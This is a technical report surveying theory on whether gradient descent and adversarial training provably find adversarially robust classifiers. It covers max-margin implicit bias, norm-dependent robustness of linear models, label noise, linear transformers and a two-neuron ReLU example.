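# Can gradient-based training provably learn robust networks, and on which data does it fail?

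## What it means for training to find a robust network

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are formulas with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the network labels a collection of examples correctly. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues observed that a change to the input too small for a person to notice can change a trained network's answer. The change to the input is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. Researchers went on to develop many attacks and defences, while theorists tried to explain the weakness. One possible cause is the training procedure. Gradient descent, the standard method, may produce a fragile network on data for which a more robust one exists.

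### Networks, losses and perturbations

A network for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, outputs a real number N(x) whose sign is the predicted class. Its answer on an example (x, y) is correct when y·N(x) > 0, and robust at size ε when y·N(x + δ) > 0 for every perturbation δ of length at most ε. Length here is Euclidean (ℓ2). The common alternative, the ℓ∞ norm, is the largest change to any single coordinate. Robust accuracy at size ε is the share of inputs on which the answer is robust, so at ε = 0 it is ordinary accuracy. The robust radius is the largest perturbation size below which the answer stays correct on nearly all inputs. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, make "nearly all" exact by capping, within each class, the probability of drawing an input that some perturbation of length at most ε can push to the wrong answer.

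Some theorems concern robustness at the training examples, and others concern robustness at new inputs from the same distribution. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) remark in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that robustness at the training examples should be easier to achieve.

Most of the theory concerns two-layer ReLU networks, which have the form

N(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ).

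Each term is a neuron, with input weights wⱼ, a bias bⱼ and an output weight vⱼ. A neuron is active on x when wⱼ·x + bⱼ is positive, and otherwise contributes nothing. The vector θ contains all the parameters. Multiplying θ by a positive number α multiplies the output by α². A network is homogeneous if this scaling multiplies its output by αᴸ for some fixed power L. The sign of its output, and therefore its robust radius, depends only on the direction of θ.

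Training lowers a loss, which is small when the network's outputs have the correct sign and are large in magnitude. For training example i, the quantity qᵢ = yᵢN(xᵢ) is positive when the output is correct. The exponential loss on that example is e^(−qᵢ), the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−qᵢ)), and the training loss 𝓛(θ) is the sum over all examples. Both losses approach zero as qᵢ grows but never reach it, so larger weights still lower the loss even after the network classifies every example correctly.

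Gradient descent repeats the step θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇𝓛(θ(t)), where η is the learning rate. Gradient flow is its limit as η goes to zero, the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇𝓛(θ). (At the kink of the ReLU, where no derivative exists, the theory allows any slope between 0 and 1.) Running either one on the unperturbed examples is standard training. Adversarial training instead solves a min-max problem:

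minimise over θ the sum over i of max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(yᵢN(xᵢ + δᵢ)).

The inner maximum is the loss under the worst perturbation of each example, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. For a linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact solution, which makes theorems easier to prove. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) proves that, with logistic loss and ℓ∞ perturbations, gradient descent turns the weights towards a robust max-margin direction. For ReLU networks, practitioners usually approximate the inner maximum with a few gradient steps on the perturbation δ.

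### Four questions

In 2018, Bubeck and colleagues listed four mutually exclusive reasons why every known classification algorithm might be vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, the data are sufficient but the computation is intractable, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. We can ask whether each reason applies to a particular data distribution.

We can attribute a failure to learn a robust classifier to the optimiser only if such a classifier exists, and none exists when inputs of opposite classes lie close together. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses well-separated clusters.

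The data usually suffice to identify a robust network if computing time is unlimited. Bubeck and colleagues showed that when a finite family of classifiers contains a robust one, a learner can find a robust classifier by trying every member and keeping the one with the lowest robust error. The number of examples this requires is proportional to the logarithm of the family's size, so a family exponentially large in the dimension d needs only on the order of d examples.

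Even when a robust classifier exists, there is not always a fast algorithm that can find it. The same paper constructs a task on which ordinary learning is easy and robust learning needs few examples, but any algorithm that learns from estimated averages over the data needs exponentially many such averages to learn robustly. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) adds another possibility, that robust classifiers exist for a task but none of them runs efficiently.

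The rest of this report is mainly about whether gradient descent finds a robust network. This question is narrower than whether some fast algorithm can find one, because the method, architecture, initial weights and learning rate are fixed. Gradient descent can fail on data where another fast algorithm succeeds. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir prove that on some data gradient flow ends at fragile networks although robust ones exist. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, prove that for certain mixtures of Gaussian clusters standard training finds a robust classifier with no added defence.

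### Where gradient flow ends

Many settings of the weights fit the same training examples. A training method's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some of these settings rather than others. A theorem describes this bias for homogeneous networks. Lyu and Li (2019) proved most of the theorem in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) supplied a missing piece in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*.

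Suppose that the network is homogeneous, that the loss is exponential or logistic, and that at some time the training loss falls below ℓ(0), the loss on a single example when the output is zero. (That is 1 for the exponential loss and log 2 for the logistic.) Then under gradient flow the loss tends to zero, the norm ‖θ(t)‖ tends to infinity, and the direction θ(t)/‖θ(t)‖ converges to that of a KKT point of the max-margin problem

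minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

The condition on the loss requires the network to have fitted the data. Losses are positive, so if their sum is below ℓ(0), each is below ℓ(0) and every qᵢ is positive. Frei and colleagues average the loss over n examples, so their threshold is 1/n. The theorem requires no assumptions about the network's width, the initial weights or the data, but it does not guarantee that training will reach the threshold.

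Lyu and Li showed that every limit point of the direction θ(t)/‖θ(t)‖ is a KKT direction, but the direction could still move among several of these forever without converging. They gave a smooth homogeneous function on which the direction circles forever under gradient flow. Ji and Telgarsky ruled this out for networks made of the usual homogeneous layers by showing that the direction's path has finite length.

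The quantity behind the max-margin problem is the parameter-space margin, the smallest yᵢN(θ; xᵢ) divided by ‖θ‖^L, with L = 2 for two-layer networks. Keeping every correct-class output at 1 or more with the smallest possible weights is the same task as making the smallest output as large as possible with weights of fixed norm. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions are the first-order conditions for an optimum. They require numbers λ₁, …, λₙ, one per example, such that:

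1. θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇N(θ; xᵢ), with the gradient taken in θ. The parameters are a weighted sum of the directions in which each example's correct-class output would grow fastest.
2. yᵢN(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for all i. Every example satisfies the constraint.
3. λᵢ ≥ 0 for all i. An example can only pull the parameters towards classifying it correctly.
4. λᵢ = 0 whenever yᵢN(θ; xᵢ) > 1. Only the examples with the smallest output, those "on the margin", have any influence.

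We can see informally why gradient flow leads to these conditions. With the exponential loss, the velocity of the weights is Σᵢ e^(−qᵢ) yᵢ ∇N(θ; xᵢ). The direction of θ can stop changing only if this sum points along θ, which is the first condition with λᵢ proportional to e^(−qᵢ). As the weights grow, all the qᵢ grow too, and if an example's qᵢ stays even 10 per cent above the minimum, its share of the sum tends to zero, which gives the fourth condition.

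For a single neuron the first condition becomes

wⱼ = vⱼ Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ sᵢⱼ xᵢ and bⱼ = vⱼ Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ sᵢⱼ,

where sᵢⱼ is 1 if neuron j is active on example i, 0 if it is inactive, and something in between if the example sits exactly at the kink. Every neuron's input weights are thus a combination of training examples on the margin. This makes the theorem useful for robustness, because one can show that all networks of this form are fragile on a given dataset without following the training trajectory at all.

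A KKT point of the max-margin problem need not solve it. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives an example with two neurons, no biases and two inputs, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both with label +1. If one neuron starts active on both inputs with a positive output weight, and the other starts inactive on both, the inactive neuron has zero gradient and never moves. The active neuron has to fit both inputs, so it turns to point straight up, where its output depends only on the small second coordinate. The limit is w₁ = (0, 2), v₁ = 2, with squared norm 8. Giving each input its own neuron would achieve the same margin with a squared norm of about 3.9. The limit is not even a local optimum, and the gap grows without bound as the inputs approach opposite directions. In this small network, the bad start has a probability of only about 0.6 per cent if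 the initial directions are uniformly random, but the example still rules out any general claim that gradient flow maximises the margin. A theorem that covers every KKT point for a dataset avoids this difficulty.

The direction of the weights can also take very long to settle, because for a two-layer network the loss falls roughly like 1/(t log t) and the norm of the weights grows only like √(log t). When Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on the handwritten digits of MNIST at a constant learning rate, the normalised margin after 10,000 passes through the data was about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ and still rising. A schedule that raised the learning rate as the loss fell brought it to 1.2 × 10⁻³. Their theorem for gradient descent, unlike the one for gradient flow, requires a smooth network and so excludes ReLU networks. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends the KKT result to steepest descent in any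 norm, including sign gradient descent, with that norm replacing the Euclidean one in the max-margin problem. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) determines how fast gradient descent converges for a ReLU network with two neurons and two training points.

### A large margin with the boundary close by

For a linear classifier, the sign of w·x decides the class, and y(w·x)/‖w‖ is exactly the distance from x to the decision boundary, so maximising the margin maximises robustness. For ReLU networks the link is weaker. Lyu and Li note that the normalised margin, divided by a constant that limits how fast the output can change with the input, is a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. The distance can shrink even while this bound rises, but in their experiments longer training did increase the distance on both training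 and test images.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir give an example of this. It has 100 training inputs in dimension d = 100. The i-th input has 10 in coordinate i and 0 elsewhere, so every input has norm 10. Inputs 1 to 50 have label +1, and the others have label −1. Two networks each have one neuron per input, and each neuron's output weight is its input's label. In the network with biases, neuron j computes max(0, 0.2xⱼ − 1), where xⱼ is the j-th coordinate of the input x. In the network without biases, it computes max(0, 0.1xⱼ). Both networks output the label exactly on every training input.

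With biases, a neuron is active only when its coordinate exceeds 5. A perturbation shorter than 5 leaves the large coordinate above 5 and all the others below it, so only the correct neuron contributes and the classification doesn't change. Without biases, every other coordinate is at the activation threshold of its neuron, so the slightest increase activates it. Adding 0.4 to each of the fifty coordinates that belong to class −1 changes the output for an input of class +1 from 1 to 1 − 50 × 0.1 × 0.4 = −1. This perturbation has length 2.8, and one half as long already brings the output to zero. For general d, the network with biases withstands any perturbation shorter than √d/2, while a perturbation of length 2.8 is enough to change the other network's classification however large d is.

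A fair comparison of the two networks' margins uses the smallest-norm version of each, because multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by a positive constant and dividing its output weight by the same constant can change the norm but not what the network computes. In that version, each output weight has the same magnitude as the vector of the neuron's input weights and bias. (*Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021) proves that every KKT direction is balanced in this way for networks without biases that use the leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs.) The squared norm is about 204 for the robust network, which has biases, and 20 for the fragile one, which has none, so the fragile network has about ten times the parameter-space margin.

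The biases account for the difference. They add to the norm without raising the outputs at the training inputs, which are the only points where the max-margin problem constrains the network. They help at the points around those inputs. But comparing two hand-built networks does not establish where training ends.

### Lazy training and feature learning

A second body of theory describes networks whose weights hardly move. If θ stays close to its initial value θ₀, the network behaves like its linear approximation there,

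N(θ; x) ≈ N(θ₀; x) + ∇N(θ₀; x)·(θ − θ₀),

and training only chooses the coefficients of a fixed set of functions. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) gave this behaviour its name, and showed that large initial weights bring it about in two-layer ReLU networks. In the limit of infinite width, under the standard scaling, the network becomes a kernel method: it predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs through a similarity function, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), that training does not alter. The alternative is feature learning, also called the rich regime, in which neurons turn towards directions present in the data. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), the scale of the initial weights, the learning rate and the width together decide which regime a very wide network is in.

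The two theories can apply to the same network at different times. By the KKT theorem, the weights grow without limit once the data are fitted, so a network of finite width must eventually leave the neighbourhood of θ₀. Ji and Telgarsky trained a two-layer network of 10,000 neurons on simple synthetic data and found that its predictions kept changing after it had classified every example correctly, and were not close to the corresponding kernel classifier's predictions. Results about KKT points, such as those of Frei and colleagues, therefore belong to feature learning. The theory of robustness is less developed for lazy networks. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) described the robustness of lazy networks produced by standard training as largely unexplored.

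### Inputs of norm √d and inputs of norm 1

A robust radius of 5 means little without the size of the inputs. Some authors give their inputs norm √d, which corresponds to coordinates of ordinary size, around 1 each. No radius can then be of larger order than √d, because no two inputs are more than 2√d apart. *Feature Averaging* (2024), for instance, places cluster centres at norm √d and adds Gaussian noise of variance 1 in every coordinate. Others use norm 1. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, take centres of norm 1 and noise of variance α²/d per coordinate, which for α = 1 is the same picture shrunk by a factor of √d. To convert, divide every length by √d:

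| Quantity | Norm √d | Norm 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance per coordinate | σ² | σ²/d |
| Typical length of the noise | σ√d | σ |
| Distance between orthogonal centres | √(2d) | √2 |
| Half that distance | √(d/2) | √2/2 ≈ 0.71 |
| Radius r | r | r/√d |

When d = 10,000, a radius of 10 on the larger scale is a radius of 0.1 on the smaller one. Frei and colleagues proved their fragility result for cluster centres of norm √d. Min and Vidal convert it to the smaller scale, where the attack has a radius on the order of 1/√K for K clusters.

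The conversion is exact for a fixed classifier, because multiplying each wⱼ by √d and leaving the biases and output weights unchanged gives the same outputs on the shrunken inputs. Training is harder to convert. Gradients depend on the size of the inputs, so a learning rate or initial scale is specific to the input scale its theorem uses. The max-margin problem also changes when the network has biases, because rescaling the inputs changes the size of the biases relative to the input weights. In the hundred-input example, shrinking the inputs to norm 1 reduces the fragile network's margin advantage from a factor of ten to √5, about 2.2.

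## Linearly separable data: gradient descent finds the widest gap, measured in one norm

A dataset is linearly separable if a hyperplane, a flat boundary, separates the examples labelled +1 from those labelled −1. A linear classifier, which outputs w·x, can then fit the data with many weight vectors w. Gradient descent converges to the classifier most robust to ℓ2 perturbations of the training examples, but that classifier can be far from the most robust to perturbations measured in another norm.

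### The limit of gradient descent

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that for any separable dataset, any initial weights and any sufficiently small learning rate, gradient descent on the logistic or exponential loss follows

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the solution of the max-margin problem: minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ w·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every i. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset and otherwise grows no faster than log log t, so the direction of w converges to that of ŵ.

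This happens because, as in the KKT theorem for homogeneous networks, the examples with the smallest outputs come to dominate the gradient. But for a linear classifier the max-margin problem is convex, so only its solution satisfies the KKT conditions, and a bad start cannot trap training at a worse point, as it can in a ReLU network with two neurons. The logarithm appears because the gradient shrinks during training. With a single example x = 1 and the exponential loss, gradient flow is dw/dt = e^(−w), which gives w = log(t + constant).

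After t steps of gradient descent, the loss falls like 1/t, but for almost every dataset the error in the direction falls only like 1/log t, so halving that error means squaring the number of steps. Smorodinsky and colleagues also find a 1/log t rate in a small ReLU network. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow convergence explains why long training helps in practice. When they trained a convolutional network on the CIFAR-10 images, its validation error fell from 12.4 per cent after 50 passes through the data to 8.9 per cent after 4,000. The validation loss meanwhile more than doubled, because larger weights increase the loss on images the network still misclassifies.

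The theorem concerns classifiers without a bias term. Practitioners often add one by giving every input an extra coordinate equal to 1, and the max-margin problem then minimises ‖w‖² + b². This can move the boundary away from the most robust position. For example, take two one-dimensional inputs, 5 with label +1 and −1 with label −1. The most robust boundary is at 2, a distance of 3 from each input. The solution with the extra coordinate is w = ½, b = −½, which puts the boundary at 1, a distance of 2 from the negative example.

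### The same classifier under other norms

A perturbation of size at most ε can lower the correct-class output of a linear classifier by at most ε‖w‖∗, where ‖·‖∗ is the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, and the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞. The classifier therefore resists every perturbation smaller than

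the minimum over i of yᵢ w·xᵢ / ‖w‖∗.

Gradient descent maximises this ratio with ‖w‖₂ in the denominator, whereas robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations depends on ‖w‖₁.

On a dataset with two inputs, (3, 1, 1) labeled +1 and (−3, −1, −1) labeled −1, gradient descent converges to the direction (3, 1, 1). The resulting classifier has the largest possible ℓ2 radius, √11, or about 3.3. But its ℓ∞ radius is 2.2, because subtracting 2.2 from every coordinate of the positive input gives (0.8, −1.2, −1.2), which lies on the boundary. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has a larger ℓ∞ radius of 3.

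The difference between the ℓ∞ radius that gradient descent reaches and the best possible one grows with the dimension. Suppose the positive input has 10 in its first coordinate and 1 in each of a hundred others. Gradient descent again weights each coordinate by its size. The hundred small coordinates contribute half of the output, and an ℓ∞ attacker can change all of them at once. The resulting ℓ∞ radius is 200/110, about 1.8, while a classifier that uses only the first coordinate has a radius of 10. With m coordinates of size 1 and one of size √m, gradient descent's radius stays below 2 for every m, while the best radius is √m.

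A different optimiser converges to a different classifier. Steepest descent in a given norm takes the step that lowers the loss fastest relative to the step's length in that norm. In the ℓ2 norm it is gradient descent. In the ℓ1 norm it is coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient, and in the ℓ∞ norm it is sign gradient descent, which changes every weight by the same amount. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) extends the max-margin theorem to all these methods, with the method's own norm in place of ‖w‖₂. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, combined this theorem with the duality formula and concluded that each method finds the linear classifier most robust to perturbations in the dual of its norm. For the input (3, 1, 1), the radii are:

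| Training method | Limit direction | ℓ1 radius | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign gradient descent | (1, 1, 1) | 5.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Gradient descent | (3, 1, 1) | 3.7 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0, 0) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Standard training is enough to achieve this robustness, but only with an optimiser chosen to suit the attack. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam, a widely used optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, reached zero training error but did not converge to the ℓ2 max-margin direction.

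The way a model expresses w also matters. Suppose each weight is a product, wⱼ = uⱼvⱼ, and gradient descent trains u and v. The classifier is still linear in x, but the max-margin problem now minimises Σⱼ(uⱼ² + vⱼ²). For a given wⱼ, the smallest value of uⱼ² + vⱼ² is 2|wⱼ|, so the problem is equivalent to minimising ‖w‖₁. Its solution for the input (3, 1, 1) is the ℓ∞-robust direction (1, 0, 0). Faghri and colleagues prove a related result for linear convolutional networks, in which the Fourier coefficients of successive layers are multiplied together. Those networks are robust to perturbations whose Fourier coefficients are all small.

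Both effects persist when training is adversarial. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) examines which regularisation best suits each kind of perturbation for linear models. It shows that the optimiser and the architecture can each significantly affect how robust an adversarially trained model is on new inputs.

### What adversarial training changes

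The worst perturbation lowers yᵢ w·xᵢ by ε‖w‖∗, so the adversarial loss on example i is ℓ(yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖∗), which is still convex in w. Let γ be the largest margin any linear classifier achieves, measured in the attack's norm. If ε is below γ, some linear classifier separates all the perturbed examples, so the loss can approach zero.

Training against ℓ2 perturbations does not change the limit, because it lowers every example's margin by the same ε. It does change how long training takes. Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, illustrate the slowness of standard training with a single input (1, 0), labelled +1, and initial weights (0, c). The second weight never changes, because the input is zero there, while the first grows like log t. The best possible margin is 1. If c = 5, a margin of 0.99 requires the first weight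 to reach about 35, which takes on the order of 10¹⁵ steps at learning rate 1. (The paper's theorem puts the time to reach margin α at exp(c/(1 − α)) or more. That is too high, since the first weight needs to reach only αc/√(1 − α²), but the time is still exponential.)

Adversarial training replaces the input with (1, 0) − εw/‖w‖. Its second coordinate is negative whenever the second weight is positive, so every step shrinks that weight. While the margin is below ε, the perturbed example is on the wrong side of the boundary and its gradient does not vanish. Charles and colleagues prove that, for inputs of norm at most 1, adversarial gradient descent reaches margin ε after a number of steps polynomial in 1/(γ − ε).

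Their proof for the perceptron, an older rule that updates w only when it misclassifies an example, bounds the number of updates. Let w* be the unit vector with margin γ, and start from w = 0. Each update on a perturbed example raises w·w* by at least γ − ε and raises ‖w‖² by at most (1 + ε)². After T updates, w·w* is at least T(γ − ε), while ‖w‖ is at most (1 + ε)√T. Since w·w* cannot exceed ‖w‖, T is at most ((1 + ε)/(γ − ε))². With γ = 1 and ε = 0.9, the bound is 361 updates.

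The speed comes from combining perturbed examples with gradient steps. Charles and colleagues also consider a version of adversarial training that adds each round's perturbed examples to the dataset and then picks any classifier that separates all the data. Even with a dataset of just two points, the margin can stay small for exponentially many rounds in the dimension, because each new example rules out only a small region of directions and a high-dimensional space has exponentially many directions that are far apart.

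The direction also converges faster under adversarial training. In *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved a rate of about 1/√T after T steps, up to logarithmic factors, compared with 1/log T for standard training. The part of w perpendicular to the max-margin direction stays bounded, so the error in the direction shrinks as ‖w‖ grows. The adversarial loss is roughly e^(−(γ−ε)‖w‖) and falls about as fast as 1/t, so ‖w‖ is about log t/(γ − ε). For a fixed ε, this argument improves the rate only by a constant factor. To get the 1/√T rate, Li and colleagues set ε closer to γ for longer planned runs, which requires knowing γ before training. On four points in the plane with γ = 1, training at ε = 0.95 turned the weights towards the max-margin direction much faster than standard training did.

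Adversarial training against ℓ∞ perturbations changes which classifier gradient descent converges to. Li and colleagues show that the limit is the vector w of unit ℓ2 norm that maximises the smallest value of yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖₁. This objective combines the optimiser's ℓ2 norm with the ℓ1 norm introduced by the attack. For the input (3, 1, 1) and ε up to 1, the solution is proportional to (3 − ε, 1 − ε, 1 − ε). The ℓ∞ radius is 2.2 after standard training and 2.4 after training at ε = 0.5. Training at ε = 1 removes the two small coordinates and gives the best possible radius, 3. In the example with a hundred small coordinates, training at ε = 1 raises the radius from 1.8 to 10. On other datasets, ε may have to approach γ before the limit is close to the best ℓ∞ classifier. The guaranteed convergence rate is also only log n/log t for n examples.

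If ε exceeds γ, no linear classifier separates all the perturbed examples. The loss then has a minimum at finite weights, and standard training with a suitable penalty on ‖w‖∗ would reach the same minimum.

### Label noise

Real data often contain wrong labels, which can make even the unperturbed examples impossible to separate with a linear classifier. *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise* (Zou, Frei and Gu, 2021) therefore compares the result of adversarial training with the best linear classifier. Let OPT be the lowest robust error that any linear classifier without a bias achieves on the distribution. The analysis allows the labels to depend on the inputs in any way, but requires that few inputs fall close to any given hyperplane through the origin, as is true of a standard Gaussian.

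With the logistic loss and ℓ2 perturbations, adversarial training reaches a robust error of order √OPT, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors and the constants, an OPT of 1 per cent gives a bound of 10 per cent. A convex loss grows without limit on a confidently misclassified example, so a few wrong labels can move the boundary far. Replacing it with a sigmoidal loss, which levels off, improves the bound to order OPT, but the sigmoidal loss is not convex.

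The bounds for ℓ∞ perturbations are weaker because they grow with the dimension d. They are of order d^(1/4)√OPT + d^(1/2)OPT for the convex loss and d^(1/4)OPT for the sigmoidal loss. For d = 10,000 and an OPT of 1 per cent, the convex-loss bound exceeds 100 per cent and so guarantees nothing, while the sigmoidal-loss bound is about 10 per cent. If the noise flips each label at random with a fixed probability, an efficient algorithm can learn a robust linear classifier for any ℓp perturbation without assumptions about the inputs, according to *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (2020).

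### From linear classifiers to networks

Unlike a linear model, a network with a non-linear activation has no formula for the worst perturbation, and its loss is not convex. *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bochen Lyu and Zhanxing Zhu, 2022) extends the max-margin results to adversarially trained networks. In deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn, the product of the matrices converges to the max-margin direction of the original dataset when the data is separable. For non-linear homogeneous networks trained with ℓ2 or ℓ∞ perturbations from common gradient-based attacks, gradient flow converges to a KKT point of a max-margin problem on the perturbed examples.

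Constraining the outputs at the perturbed points as well as at the training inputs removes one source of fragility. However, a KKT point is still not guaranteed to be the best solution, and the constraint covers only the perturbations that the attack finds.

*Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Poorya Mianjy and Raman Arora, 2023) analyses the attack and the training together. An attacker usually tries to maximise the training loss. For the logistic loss, the gradient of log(1 + e^(−q)) almost vanishes when the correct-class output q is large, so the attack can stall on the examples that the network classifies most confidently. Mianjy and Arora instead maximise −log(1 + e^q), which is the same loss reflected about the origin. Its gradient is largest on those examples, which lets them prove that the attack converges. For linearly separable data, they also determine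 how many steps adversarial training of a two-layer network needs, for any width and any initial weights. Because a linear classifier can fit such data, the theorem does not show whether adversarial training can find a robust boundary that must be nonlinear.

### Overlapping classes and a linear transformer

Gradient descent may not find the most ℓ2-robust classifier when the data are not separable. Suppose the inputs are x = yμ + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ. The two classes overlap, so with unlimited data the logistic loss has a minimum at finite weights, in the direction Σ⁻¹μ, which is the most accurate direction on unperturbed inputs. For ℓ2 perturbations of size ε, the most robust direction is (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where I is the identity matrix and τ grows with ε.

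The standard and robust solutions can be very different. Let μ = (3, 0.3), and let the noise have variance 1 in the first coordinate and 0.01 in the second, so that a typical input has norm around 3. The standard solution is (3, 30), which relies mostly on the second coordinate because it has so little noise. It misclassifies about one unperturbed input in 90,000, but perturbations of length 1 raise its error to 99.8 per cent. The robust direction, about (2.0, 0.6), has an error of 2 per cent under the same attack and 0.1 per cent on unperturbed inputs.

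For some distributions, no training method can produce a robust classifier. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, compare two mixtures with noise of variance 1 in every coordinate. One has mean (6, 0, …, 0), and the other has mean 6/√d in every coordinate. Both means have Euclidean norm 6, and without an attack the best classifier makes about one error in a billion on either mixture. Under ℓ∞ perturbations of size 6/√d, the lowest possible error on the first mixture stays close to one in a billion when d is large. On the second it is 50 per cent, because the attacker can cancel the mean.

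*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, October 2026) proved that a network can learn to produce the robust direction for tasks it has not seen. A transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, has attention layers that combine information from all the items in a sequence. A linear transformer omits the usual normalisation of the attention weights. The tasks are Gaussian mixtures with the same μ and Σ, each with its own random rotation. The transformer receives N correctly labelled, unperturbed examples of a task, followed by a query that an attacker has perturbed by less than ‖μ‖ in ℓ2 norm. Without changing its weights, it computes a linear classifier from the examples and applies it to the query.

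With weights that minimise the adversarial loss over T training tasks, a deep enough transformer has robust error on a new task within order 1/√T + 1/N of the lowest any classifier can achieve. Standard training falls short by a fixed amount even with unlimited data, unless μ lies in directions where the noise has equal variance. But these results concern global minimisers, and the loss is not jointly convex in the weights because the layers multiply one another.

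To show that training can reach such a solution, Kumano considers a two-layer transformer and trains only the last layer's key–query matrix Q, which controls how strongly the query responds to each example. The vector θ(Q) that the transformer applies to the query is then a linear function of Q plus a constant. The output under the worst perturbation is yθ(Q)·x minus the perturbation size times ‖θ(Q)‖. This is concave in Q, so applying a convex decreasing loss to it gives a convex function of Q. Adversarial training of a linear classifier is convex for the same reason.

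Training uses subgradient flow, a version of gradient flow that allows for the point θ(Q) = 0, where the norm has no derivative. After training time s, the excess robust error on a new task is of order 1/s + 1/√T + 1/N. The theorem covers at most two distinct noise variances among the directions that μ occupies, and it assumes that Q stays bounded throughout training.

Kumano's experiments go beyond these conditions. Kumano trained all the layers of linear transformers with Adam on mixtures in 100 dimensions with ten distinct variances. With adversarial training, a ten-layer model came close to the lowest possible robust error, and a two-layer model did nearly as well. With standard training, the ten-layer model's robust error stayed far above that minimum. Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with ordinary attention to distinguish pairs of image classes from Caltech-256, and tested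 them on classes absent from training. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 23.8 to 62.4 per cent and lowered accuracy on unperturbed images from 78.0 to 74.6 per cent.

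## Two points and two neurons: learning rate and training time

Gradient descent is as slow on a very small ReLU network as it usually is on a linear classifier. Smorodinsky and colleagues study two training inputs on a line, x = −1 with label −1 and x = 1 with label +1, and the network

N(x) = max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂).

Training changes w₁, b₁, w₂ and b₂, while the output weights stay at +1 and −1. The loss is the exponential loss averaged over the two points. Both inputs have norm 1, and the most robust boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from each.

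The network is homogeneous, so the KKT theorem applies once the loss is below ½. Smorodinsky and colleagues check every arrangement of the two neurons and find only one KKT direction, (w₁, b₁, w₂, b₂) proportional to (1, 1, −1, 1). With these weights, the output is proportional to x between the two points, so the boundary is at 0. Gradient flow therefore converges to the most robust classifier. Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate η of at most 0.5 has the same limit, but for almost every initialization with a loss below ½, its robust distance after t steps falls short of 1 by an amount of order 1/ln t, and no less. Smorodinsky and colleagues know of no earlier lower bound of this kind for a non-linear model.

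### Why the boundary moves so slowly

When the loss is below ½, neuron 1 is active on the point +1 and neuron 2 on the point −1. Either neuron may also be active on the other point, but the gradient from that point lowers wx + b there until the neuron switches off. After a finite number of steps, each neuron is active on only one point.

From then on, the correct-class outputs at the two points are m₁ = w₁ + b₁ and m₂ = b₂ − w₂. A gradient step adds ½ηe^(−m₁) to both w₁ and b₁, adds ½ηe^(−m₂) to b₂, and subtracts ½ηe^(−m₂) from w₂. Each step therefore raises m₁ by ηe^(−m₁), so after t steps m₁ is about ln(ηt). The same holds for m₂, so the two outputs become nearly equal even if they started far apart. The steps never change w₁ − b₁ or w₂ + b₂.

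The decision boundary is the point where the two neurons cancel,

x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

As m₁ and m₂ approach each other, the numerator tends to C = ½(w₁ − b₁ + w₂ + b₂), which stays constant during this phase. The denominator grows like ln(ηt). If C = 1, moving the boundary to within 0.01 of the centre requires a denominator of about 100, which takes about e^100/η steps, or more than 10⁴³. The only exception is C = 0, which has probability zero if the initial weights come from a continuous distribution.

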